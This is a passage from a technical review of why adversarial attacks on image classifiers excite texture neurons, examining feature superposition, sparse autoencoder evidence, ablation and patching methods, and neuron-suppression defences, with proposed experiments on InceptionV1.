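In model A, class 3 overlaps strongly with the target but takes no part in the attack, because it overlaps just as strongly with the source. Likewise, in the panda example, the scales neuron's activation rises only if the scales direction lies closer to "armadillo" than to "panda".

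### Toy networks in which researchers control the overlap

Stevinson and colleagues tested the formula on an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers divided into groups, one group per class, and the correct answer is the class whose group has the largest sum. The researchers can therefore recompute the correct answer after an attack and check that only the network's answer has changed. The network first compresses the list into a few dimensions and then computes the class scores from them.

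PGD's perturbations closely matched the predicted ones. Their cosine similarity fell slightly in larger networks, from 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions to 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a cosine similarity of 0.00.

This agreement is weaker evidence for interference than it looks. In a linear network, the gradient that PGD follows is built from differences between class directions, so PGD could hardly have found a different direction. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. Two attacks that don't compute gradients also found the predicted direction, though less exactly, with similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 for 90 classes. But any perturbation that raises the target class's score above the source's in a linear network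 must point partly in the predicted direction, so zero is too low a baseline for the similarity of successful attacks.

The experiments that vary the overlap are more convincing. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the network placed the class directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. They also trained networks with more and more classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attack.

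| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy under attack, network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy under attack, network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy falls steeply as the number of classes per dimension rises. At two or more classes per dimension, the wider network is more accurate at the same ratio, so accuracy does not depend on the ratio alone. In a further control, the researchers forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not affect that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

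Gorton and Lewis used a different toy network, a simplified version of one that other researchers introduced in 2022 to study superposition. It compresses 100 features into 20 neurons and is trained to rebuild them. Its designers could control superposition by changing how often each feature occurs, because the network stores more features when they are rarer. Shi and colleagues report that in the 2022 work, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed.

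Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks, ranging from one in which every feature was always present to one in which each was present a tenth of the time. Attacks could change the input by up to a tenth of its average length. Networks that stored more features per neuron were more vulnerable. For attacks calculated directly from the overlaps, the correlation between features per neuron and vulnerability was about 0.99. However, vulnerability dipped where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs, possibly because raising one feature in a pair makes the other's reading negative, and the network's ReLU turns negative readings into zero.

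Gorton and Lewis also ran the experiment in reverse, attacking half of the training inputs. The networks became more resistant and stored fewer features per neuron. In the pair of networks they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard network as in the resistant one. The resistant networks withstood attacks better than their number of features would predict, which Gorton and Lewis attribute to how the features were arranged. This fits the two three-class models, where the arrangement alone determined how well the attack worked.

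These experiments show that overlap can cause adversarial examples when a network has to compress known features, but they can't show how much of the vulnerability of a network like InceptionV1 comes from overlap.

### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Real classifiers are harder to study because nobody has a list of their features. Stevinson and colleagues got around this by treating the classes as features, since the weights of the last layer contain one direction for each class. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and inserted a layer of 2 to 10 dimensions just before the class scores. For an attack from "truck" to "car", they then compared two numbers for every class *c*:

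predicted effect = w_c · (w_car − w_truck)

actual effect = g_c · δ

Here w_c is the class's direction in the narrow layer, g_c is the gradient of its logit with respect to the pixels, and δ is the perturbation that PGD found. The prediction uses only the network's weights, not any image. In one attack from truck to car, the perturbation also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score. Stevinson and colleagues excluded the source and target classes from the correlation because the attack is designed to change those two scores.

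| Dimensions in the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of predicted and actual effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy on clean photographs | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack (ℓ∞, 2/255) | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

Part of the 0.89 comes from having only two dimensions. All ten scores depend on the same two numbers, so an attack can only move the activity within a plane, and a successful one has to move it towards the half that favours "car". If the class directions were spread evenly and the attack's direction were random within that half, the average correlation would be 2/π, or about 0.64. The measured value is well above that, but by much less than it exceeds zero.

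The last row of the table is the bigger problem for the interference account. Stevinson and colleagues use it to argue that narrow networks are not simply worse at everything, because accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened, while accuracy under attack hardly moved. But if overlap between class directions were the main cause of the vulnerability, reducing it fivefold should have raised accuracy under attack by much more than 2.3 percentage points. The share of correct answers that survived the attack even fell, from 20% to 15%.

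In these transformers, overlap at the last layer helps predict which other classes an attack disturbs, but it is not the main reason attacks succeed. Overlap in earlier layers might be the main reason, but Stevinson and colleagues did not measure it. They think superposition may be a secondary cause in networks with spare capacity.

Features could still overlap in mixed5b, the last layer of InceptionV1, even though it has 1,024 neurons for 1,000 classes, because its activity may use fewer dimensions than it has neurons. When Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers without a narrow layer and increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the activity shrank from 29 effective dimensions to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. It would be easy to measure InceptionV1 the same way, by running ordinary photographs through it and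 counting how many directions account for 95% of the variation in mixed5b.

### Active features in attacked images

Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders, which can label a layer's features, to look for interference below the last layer. If attacks work by making many features slightly active together, an autoencoder should find more active features in an attacked image than in a clean one. Gorton and Lewis counted active features in a ResNet18, averaging over 100,000 images for each condition.

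| Place in the network | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The jump to 351 in the last stage fits the idea that false activations in one layer feed the next. But the one-step attack leaves the last stage almost unchanged. If it fooled the network on many of these images, an attack can succeed without extra features there. Random noise that changes the layer's total activity as much as PGD does would be a useful control, because any large disturbance might switch on more features.

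Gorton and Lewis corrected their paper in September 2025 because an error in their plotting code had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images in a chart of these results. They also list widths of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 for the four stages of their ResNet18, but those are the widths of a ResNet-50. The last stage of a ResNet18 has 512 neurons, so either the widths or the name of the network is wrong. This doesn't affect the comparison between clean and attacked images, but it changes the share of features that are active. With eight features per neuron, 351 active features are 9% of those in the last stage of a ResNet18 and 2% of those in the last stage of a ResNet-50.

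Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet18 networks trained against ℓ2 attacks of different strengths. The more resistant the network, the more accurately an autoencoder with a fixed number of active features could reconstruct its activity. They interpret this as less superposition, since a layer that stores fewer features is easier to describe, and they couldn't think of another explanation. One possible explanation is that adversarial training shifts networks toward simpler neurons, as Chen and colleagues found, and simpler activity may be easier to reconstruct however much the directions overlap. Shi and colleagues also cite Bereska and colleagues (2025), who counted features differently and found that the number can increase as a network becomes more resistant.

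Anyone who uses an autoencoder on attacked images should first check that the attack still works after reconstruction. Stevinson and colleagues did this in a preliminary study of CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images. They replaced a layer's activity with a version rebuilt from 49,152 features, then ran the rest of the network. In three of the four layers they report, accuracy stayed at 99% on clean images that the network had classified correctly and at 1% to 2% on the attacked versions, so the features carried nearly everything that made the attack work. In the last of the four, the replacement lowered accuracy on clean images to 86% and raised it on attacked ones to 11%, so it lost some of the information behind both the correct classifications and the attack.

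*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses such features to detect attacks on a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. The method selects the 256 features whose activity rises most under attack and flags any image that activates unusually many of them. Many of the selected features were the same for everyday photographs and medical images. Combining three layers, the detector caught 96.2% of attacked images even when the features came from a different dataset. It needed at least 128 features to work reliably, which suggests that attacks affect many features together.

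So some features become active because an image has been attacked, whatever the picture shows. If the panda's scales neuron behaves like these features, its activity is weak evidence about armadillos. Features from the earliest layer transferred best between attack methods, and the paper describes early layers as detecting textures and edges. This suggests a link between attacks in general and texture, but the inference rests on the layer's position, not on labels for individual features.

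### Why overlap does not by itself predict texture

If features interfere, an attack should excite neurons unrelated to the target class. The neurons for spider legs and car hoods that Das and colleagues found in the attack on snakes fit this well. But in their counts, the number of such neurons fell as the attack got stronger, which interference doesn't predict. If the push on every neuron grows in proportion to the attack budget, the order of the neurons should stay the same.

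An attack can also activate a seemingly unrelated neuron without any interference between features. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network stores "scales" as (0.71, 0.71) and "spider legs" as (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but both activate the first neuron equally. An attack that raises only "scales" will therefore activate that neuron. If the photographs that activate it most strongly happen to show spider legs, the attack will appear to have activated an unrelated feature.

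Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions makes neurons polysemantic without making the features overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an online essay, adds that a network could also represent features nonlinearly or build its representation without separate features. It cites an example from *Zoom In*, a study of InceptionV1, in which a neuron for cars connects to neurons in the next layer that seem to detect dogs. A "dog" neuron in the panda network may therefore help represent cars.

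The photographs that most excite a neuron can't show which case applies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts a neuron as polysemantic only if changing its activation also affects the network's behaviour for each of the concepts that excite it. To test the car-hood neuron, one would change its activation on photographs of cars and of snakes and check whether the network's answers change for both.

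Interference also needs an extra assumption to explain a preference for texture. The simplest is that the network places the scales direction near the armadillo direction because armadillos have scales. The evidence for this is mixed. In the toy task, when Stevinson and colleagues made the inputs of two classes appear together, the network put the two directions at right angles, which stops them from interfering. In their image classifiers, classes that look alike ended up close together. But when they started from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, which then made almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10, the classes ended up evenly spaced and in a different order each time.

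A different assumption is that texture features are more crowded than others, so each receives more interference. Nobody seems to have measured this in InceptionV1. If it is true, the sum of squared overlaps should be larger for texture features than for object features.

### Predicting the excited neurons from clean photographs

The test combines the overlap idea with the earlier calculation of how much each neuron's activation should change. For a small ℓ2 budget, that calculation needs only gradients on the clean panda image. The new step is to split each neuron's predicted rise by source.

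1. For each of the 832 neurons in mixed5a, compute ∇aₖ, the gradient of its average activation with respect to the pixels. Use the value before ReLU, because a neuron at zero has no gradient after it.
2. Compute *g*, the pixel gradient of the armadillo logit minus the panda logit, and split it into 832 parts according to the mixed5a neuron it passes through. Call the part that passes through neuron *j* hⱼ. The parts add up to *g*.
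3. Predict the rise of neuron *k* as the sum of ε (∇aₖ · hⱼ) / ‖g‖ over all *j*. The term with j = k is the neuron's own contribution, and the others come from overlaps.
4. Run a large set of ordinary photographs through the network and record which pairs of neurons are often strongly active on the same photograph, for example both in their top 5%.
5. Attack the pandas and compare the measured rises with the predicted ones.

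Steps 1 and 2 take 1,664 gradients per panda, so 100 pandas need about a minute and a half at 2,000 gradients a second.

Step 4 distinguishes the two meanings of overlap. "Scales" and "bumps" will often be active together on real photographs if they share pixels because they respond to the same skin, whereas "scales" and "car hood" will rarely be active together if they share pixels only because the layer is crowded. The numbers below are invented to show what the result might look like.

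| Neuron | Own contribution | Overlap with neurons often active on the same photographs | Overlap with neurons rarely active on the same photographs | Predicted rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scales | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Brown bird | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Car hood | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Here the scales neuron would rise mostly because the class score depends on it and on related neurons, and only the car-hood neuron would rise mainly through interference. If interference explains why attacks excite texture neurons, texture neurons as a group should have higher values than object neurons in the fourth column. Higher values for texture neurons in the third column would support the explanation that the network recognises armadillos by their skin.

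The fourth column gives an upper limit on interference because the test may also count patterns that both neurons respond to. This would happen with a faint pattern, such as a particular edge or a bluish tint, that seldom excites either neuron strongly.

The predictions also need a baseline, because every attack on a panda has to lower the panda logit, which will make the predicted rises for different targets resemble one another. The prediction for "armadillo" should match the measured rises under the armadillo attack better than the prediction for "school bus" does. A sensible test starts with a budget of about 0.05 and increases it to 0.5. If the predictions fail at the small budget, something is wrong with the measurement. If they fail only at the larger one, the attacked image is too far from the clean photograph for the overlaps measured there to hold.

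Repeating the test with autoencoder features instead of neurons would handle cases like the rotated pair, where the activation of the spider-leg neuron rises but that of the feature does not. This works only if the autoencoder preserves the attack's effect, and an autoencoder trained on a convolutional network may lose some information.

None of this changes the amount of superposition, so it can't prove that overlap causes the rise in activation. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to control superposition in a real network. A rough substitute would be to train copies of InceptionV1 with mixed5a at half, normal and double width. If overlap excites unrelated neurons, the wider copies should show less of this effect. The test has to measure which neurons become more active, because accuracy under attack may hardly change, as in the transformers.

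## How to test whether the attack needs the texture neurons

An attack can excite a neuron that doesn't contribute to the wrong answer. In the three-pixel example, the attack excited "brown bird", which had zero weight for "armadillo".

*Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (2021) describes a similar case in a classifier of handwritten digits. After an attack made the classifier read a 0 as a 9, four units in one layer had changed in the same way that ordinary 9s differ from ordinary 0s. Several other units had also changed strongly but seemed to have no effect on the answer. This conclusion rests on activations alone, so it could have missed effects that run through later layers. A better test is to change the neuron's activation and record what happens to the answer.

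### Three interventions on the same attack

The simplest intervention is to ablate the texture neuron while the network processes the attacked image, keeping the perturbation fixed. In the example, the perturbation (0.447, 0.224, 0) raises the armadillo logit by 2.24. With "scales" set to zero, it raises the logit by only 2 × 0.224 = 0.45, all through "outline".

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the clean image through the network but replaces one neuron's activation with its value from the attacked image. Doing this for the "scales" neuron raises the logit by 1.79, while doing it for the "brown bird" neuron has no effect.

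The third intervention is to ablate the "scales" neuron and then attack the altered network from scratch. The gradient of the armadillo logit is then (0, 2, 0), so the attacker uses the whole budget of 0.5 on the second pixel. "Outline" rises by 0.5 instead of 0.22, and the logit rises by 1.00.

| Neuron | Logit gain, neuron ablated, same perturbation | Logit gain, attacked activation copied into the clean run | Logit gain, neuron ablated, fresh attack |
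| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scales | 0.45 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| Outline | 1.79 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| Brown bird | 2.24 | 0 | 2.24 |

The first column makes "scales" look nearly indispensable because the attacker computed that perturbation for a network that still had the neuron, and put 80% of its squared length into a pixel that no longer matters. Almost any neuron that an attack relies on will look indispensable in this test. The fresh attack lets the attacker use the budget elsewhere, so only that attack can show whether every attack has to go through the neuron or whether the neuron was just the most efficient route.

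A fresh attack can still give a misleading result if the experimenter tries only one budget. Suppose "panda" leads "armadillo" by 2 logits. In the intact network, the attack closes the gap by 4.47 logits per unit of budget, so a budget of 0.45 is enough. Without "scales", the rate falls to 2 and the attack takes a budget of 1.0. An experimenter who stopped at 0.5 would see the fresh attack fail and wrongly conclude that it needs the scales neuron. Reporting the smallest budget that works avoids this mistake. Here, removing "scales" multiplies that budget by 2.24, while removing "outline" multiplies it by 1.12. "Scales" is therefore the most efficient route for the attack, but the attack can succeed without it.

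Ablation also changes the clean logit. If the scales neuron has an activation of 0.5 on the clean panda, setting it to zero lowers the armadillo logit by 0.5 before any attack. The experimenter should therefore measure the attack's gain from the ablated network's clean logit. When reusing the old perturbation, the experimenter can also reset the neuron to its clean value instead of zero, which removes only the attack's effect on that neuron.

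### When ablation and patching disagree

In the example, ablating a neuron removes exactly as much from the logit as patching it adds, because each neuron feeds the logit directly. Neurons in mixed5a affect the logit through mixed5b, and the ReLU there makes the two amounts differ.

Suppose an attack raises "scales" and "bumps" in mixed5a from 0 to 2 each, and a neuron in mixed5b computes ReLU(scales + bumps − 3). Its output under attack is 1. Ablating either mixed5a neuron lowers the output to 0, so each appears responsible for the whole effect, but copying the attacked value of just one into the clean run leaves the output at 0, so neither appears to matter.

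Now suppose that mixed5b adds the two activations but caps the sum at 2. Ablating either neuron leaves the output at 2, and copying either one alone is enough to reach 2. Ablation alone would therefore miss both neurons, just as patching alone would in the previous case. It is safer to use both methods, on groups of neurons as well as on single ones.

The rest of the layer also affects what a patch does. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a network that generates pictures of churches. When they set 20 units associated with doors to high values at one position, the network drew a door if the position was on a building, but almost never if it was on a tree or in the sky. A classifier is a different kind of network, but the attacked value of "scales" might likewise do little when all the other neurons still have their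 panda values.

### Which units change under attack

The same paper shows most clearly what a targeted attack does to units with known labels. Bau and colleagues used a version of Network Dissection to label the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They then removed units and measured how well the network could still tell one class from all the others. For "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%. Guessing would give 50%.

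Next they attacked a photograph of a ski resort to make the network call it a bedroom. The peak activations of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees fell, and those of the units for beds, people's heads and sofas rose in places where the picture showed none of these things. Across 1,000 images attacked towards various classes, the units that changed most were those most important to the original and target classes.

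This is good evidence that attacks tend to act on the units a class normally depends on. It is weaker evidence that attacks need those units, because Bau and colleagues removed units only on clean images. It also provides little evidence about texture, since their labels covered objects, parts, materials and colours but not patterns such as "scaly".

*Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve* (2020) found a similar shift across a whole layer. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, the layer's activity was closer to the centre of its activity on clean images of the target class than to the centres for other classes. If that is also true of InceptionV1, every neuron that is usually active for armadillos will tend to become more active, including some that hardly affect the logit.

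In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) compared attacks that succeeded with attacks that failed. They ranked neurons by their importance to each class, for example by how much the class's logit changed on average when they switched the neuron off. Then they ran a 50-step PGD attack on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the average change in activation.

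| Neurons important for | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The true class | −33% | −48% |
| The class predicted after the attack | +33% | (same as the true class) |
| Other classes | +0.2% | −4% |
| No class | −0.2% | −12% |

The neurons for the true class fell even further when the attack failed, so suppressing them is not enough to change the classifier's answer. Successful attacks also raised the neurons for another class. The two 33% changes are not equal amounts, because each is relative to the neurons' starting level, and neurons for "dog" probably start low on a picture of a cat. The rise ranged from 16% in one network to 57% in another. The near-zero averages for other classes could combine neurons that rose with others that fell, as in the attack on snakes that excited neurons for car hoods.

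The measure that Xu and colleagues used to tell whether a piece of a perturbation mainly raises the target's logit or mainly lowers the original's carries over to neurons. Ablate a neuron on the attacked panda and record two numbers:

d(armadillo) = armadillo logit before ablation − armadillo logit after

d(panda) = panda logit after ablation − panda logit before

r = log₂( d(armadillo) / d(panda) )

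If ablating "scales" lowers the armadillo logit from 14 to 11 and raises the panda logit from 6 to 7, then r = log₂(3/1) ≈ 1.6. Xu and colleagues call a piece of perturbation promoting if r is above 1 and suppressing if r is below −1. They replace negative differences with a small positive number so that r is always defined. For a texture neuron, a strongly negative r would mean that the attack raised its activation mainly because this lowers the panda logit, not because the texture resembles armadillo skin.

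### Defences that suppress neurons

Several groups have tried to stop attacks by reducing the activity of the neurons that attacks excite. Each of these defences is in effect an ablation experiment, and researchers later ran the new attack it requires against the defended network.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) counted how often each neuron in a network's second-to-last layer was active. On clean photographs of one class, some neurons were active often and others hardly ever. On attacked photographs, activity was spread more evenly, and many of the rarely active neurons switched on. Bai and colleagues call these neurons redundant, but a neuron that is seldom active for cats may be important for dogs. *CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks on a standard network tend to amplify neurons with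 negative weights for the true class, which are not redundant because they lower that class's score.

Bai and colleagues' defence, CAS, adds a small classifier to a layer inside the network. This classifier guesses the class, and the network then multiplies each neuron by its learned importance for that class. They reported that CAS improved resistance with each of the three kinds of adversarial training they combined it with. Their attacks took the extra classifier into account but gave it a fixed weight. Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose that weight. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

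| Network and attack (100-step PGD) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No suppression | 84.6% | 44.7% |
| CAS, attack ignores the added classifiers | 86.7% | 88.2% |
| CAS, attack aimed at one of the added classifiers | 86.7% | 43.2% |

In the middle row, the network did slightly better on attacked images than on clean ones, a clear sign that the attack was broken. An experimenter who stopped there would have concluded that suppressing neurons defeats the attack. Under the properly aimed attack, the network did no better than one without CAS. On AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, the two groups measured small effects in opposite directions. Bai and colleagues found gains of 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points for networks saved at their best point in training, and Yan and colleagues found a loss of 1.3 points at the end of training.

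Earlier defences of this type did worse. Bai and colleagues tested one that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its accuracy fell from 50.7% under ordinary PGD to 16.7% under an attack that averages out the defence's irregularities. The accuracy of another defence, which drops activations at random, fell from 46.4% to 20.0%.

Yan and colleagues proposed their own version, which turns down neurons that lower the scores of the two most likely classes. At the end of training, networks using it resisted their strongest attack 48.7% of the time, compared with 44.7% for ordinary adversarial training. But networks become less robust if ordinary adversarial training goes on too long. When they compared networks at their best point in training, the gap shrank to 49.8% with the method and 49.5% without it. For a larger network, ordinary training did better, at 54.2% compared with 52.0%.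 Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from preventing overfitting.

The defence by Kulkarni and Weng runs each image through the network twice. The first run guesses the class, and the second keeps only the 50 neurons that matter most for that class, out of 640 in one of their networks. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.2% to 58.6%. But when they counted an image as misclassified if any of nine attacks succeeded, including six computed on the undefended network, accuracy was 56.1% with and without the defence. An attack that fools the first run makes the second run keep the neurons of the wrong class. Adding random noise to the image in the first run restored a small gain, to 57.9%.

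*Fight Perturbations with Perturbations* (2021) describes a defence that strengthens influential neurons and suppresses the least influential ones. It reports that an attack designed to get round the defence succeeded only about 25% of the time. That attack ran for 10 rounds, compared with the 100 steps that Yan and colleagues used, so the result may partly reflect a weak attack. There is good reason to suspect this, because Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried to adapt their attacks. They concluded that nobody can automate the work of adapting attacks, because the attack has to fit each defence.

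In these defences, suppressing neurons often stops perturbations computed beforehand, but a new attack computed against the altered network usually regains most of the lost success. None of the defences targeted texture neurons, and most of the evidence comes from small photographs in ten classes, but the pattern is consistent enough to expect a similar result with the panda.

### Deleting the scales neuron from the panda network

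Das and colleagues left neuron deletion as future work for both of their tools. *Massif* proposed having students edit InceptionV1 and scoring them by how much the targeted attack's success rate fell. Nobody appears to have published this experiment for neurons 223, 698 and 128. *Massif* also doesn't specify whether the attack would be recomputed after each deletion. If it weren't, a lower success rate would show only that the old perturbations don't work as well on the edited network.

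Deleting one neuron will probably achieve little, because there are many ways to produce a wrong answer, as the single-neuron attacks by Suri and Evans suggest. As a control, Kulkarni and Weng gave each class 50 randomly chosen neurons and kept only those in the second run. Clean accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 85.4% for the full network. With only ten classes, almost any 50 neurons were enough. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes they kept 750 of 2,048 neurons, so InceptionV1 probably has fewer spare neurons.

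*Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022), a study of fragile neurons, removed one neuron at a time and noted that removing several would take a different method. Testing every pair in mixed5a would mean 345,696 ablations. Ablating whole groups is more practical, such as every neuron that blind labellers called a texture. Other sensible groups are Li and colleagues' clusters of neurons, grouped by their role in the prediction, and the 29 neurons that Das and colleagues found only in the weak panda attack. If that attack works by many small contributions, removing any one of the 29 should change little, but removing all of them should raise the required budget a good deal.

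A single neuron may also be the wrong thing to delete. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) argues that the meaning in a layer lies in its whole space of activations and not in individual units. Suppose the network stores "scales" as the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8) across two neurons. Ablating the first neuron leaves 64% of the scales reading in place, and it also damages anything else that the neuron helps to represent. To remove the feature itself, one subtracts the part of the activity that lies along *v*:

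a′ = a − (a · v) v

This works only if someone has found the right direction, for instance by training a sparse autoencoder on mixed5a.

Ablating a large group of neurons can wreck the network. A classifier that never answers "armadillo" resists every attack towards "armadillo", whether or not the attack needs texture neurons. Overall accuracy can hide this damage. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that mattered most for ski resorts, the network almost lost the ability to recognise them, yet its accuracy over all 365 classes only fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. The experimenter therefore has to test the altered network on real armadillos. Setting each neuron to its average value on ordinary photographs, instead of zero, does less incidental damage because the later layers then receive a more typical input.

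The fresh attack also has to be strong. PGD should start from several random points and from the perturbation that worked on the intact network. Using more than one attack method also helps. In *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), the ten most excitable neurons mostly differed between three kinds of attack, so removing the neurons that PGD excites may not remove the ones another attack uses. The result for each panda is the smallest budget at which any of the attacks succeeded. If an attack fails even with a very large budget, it is probably broken.

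Finally, the experimenter should compare the texture neurons with other neurons, because removing any 100 neurons may make the network harder to steer. This means removing 100 non-texture neurons that are about as active on ordinary photographs, and repeating this with perhaps 20 random sets. The invented numbers in this table show a result that would favour the explanation that the class depends on texture.

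| Network | Typical budget, panda to "armadillo" | Typical budget, panda to "school bus" | Real armadillos recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 0.10 | 0.12 | 80% |
| Texture neurons ablated | 0.30 | 0.13 | 45% |
| Equally active other neurons ablated | 0.11 | 0.13 | 78% |

If the budget for "school bus" also rose to 0.30, texture neurons would let the attack reach any target on a small budget, whether or not the class depends on them. If the budget for "armadillo" stayed near 0.11, the attack wouldn't need texture neurons, however strongly it excites them in the intact network.

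The experimenter should also check which neurons the fresh attack excites. If it excites neurons for claws, snouts or outlines, it is producing the "armadillo" label in a different way. If it excites other neurons that respond to small repeated patterns, the labellers missed some texture neurons, and the experimenter should add them to the group and attack again.

The experiment takes about 35 million gradients for 100 panda images, 22 versions of the network, two targets, eight budgets, ten starting points and 100 steps per attack. At 2,000 gradients a second, that is only about five hours.
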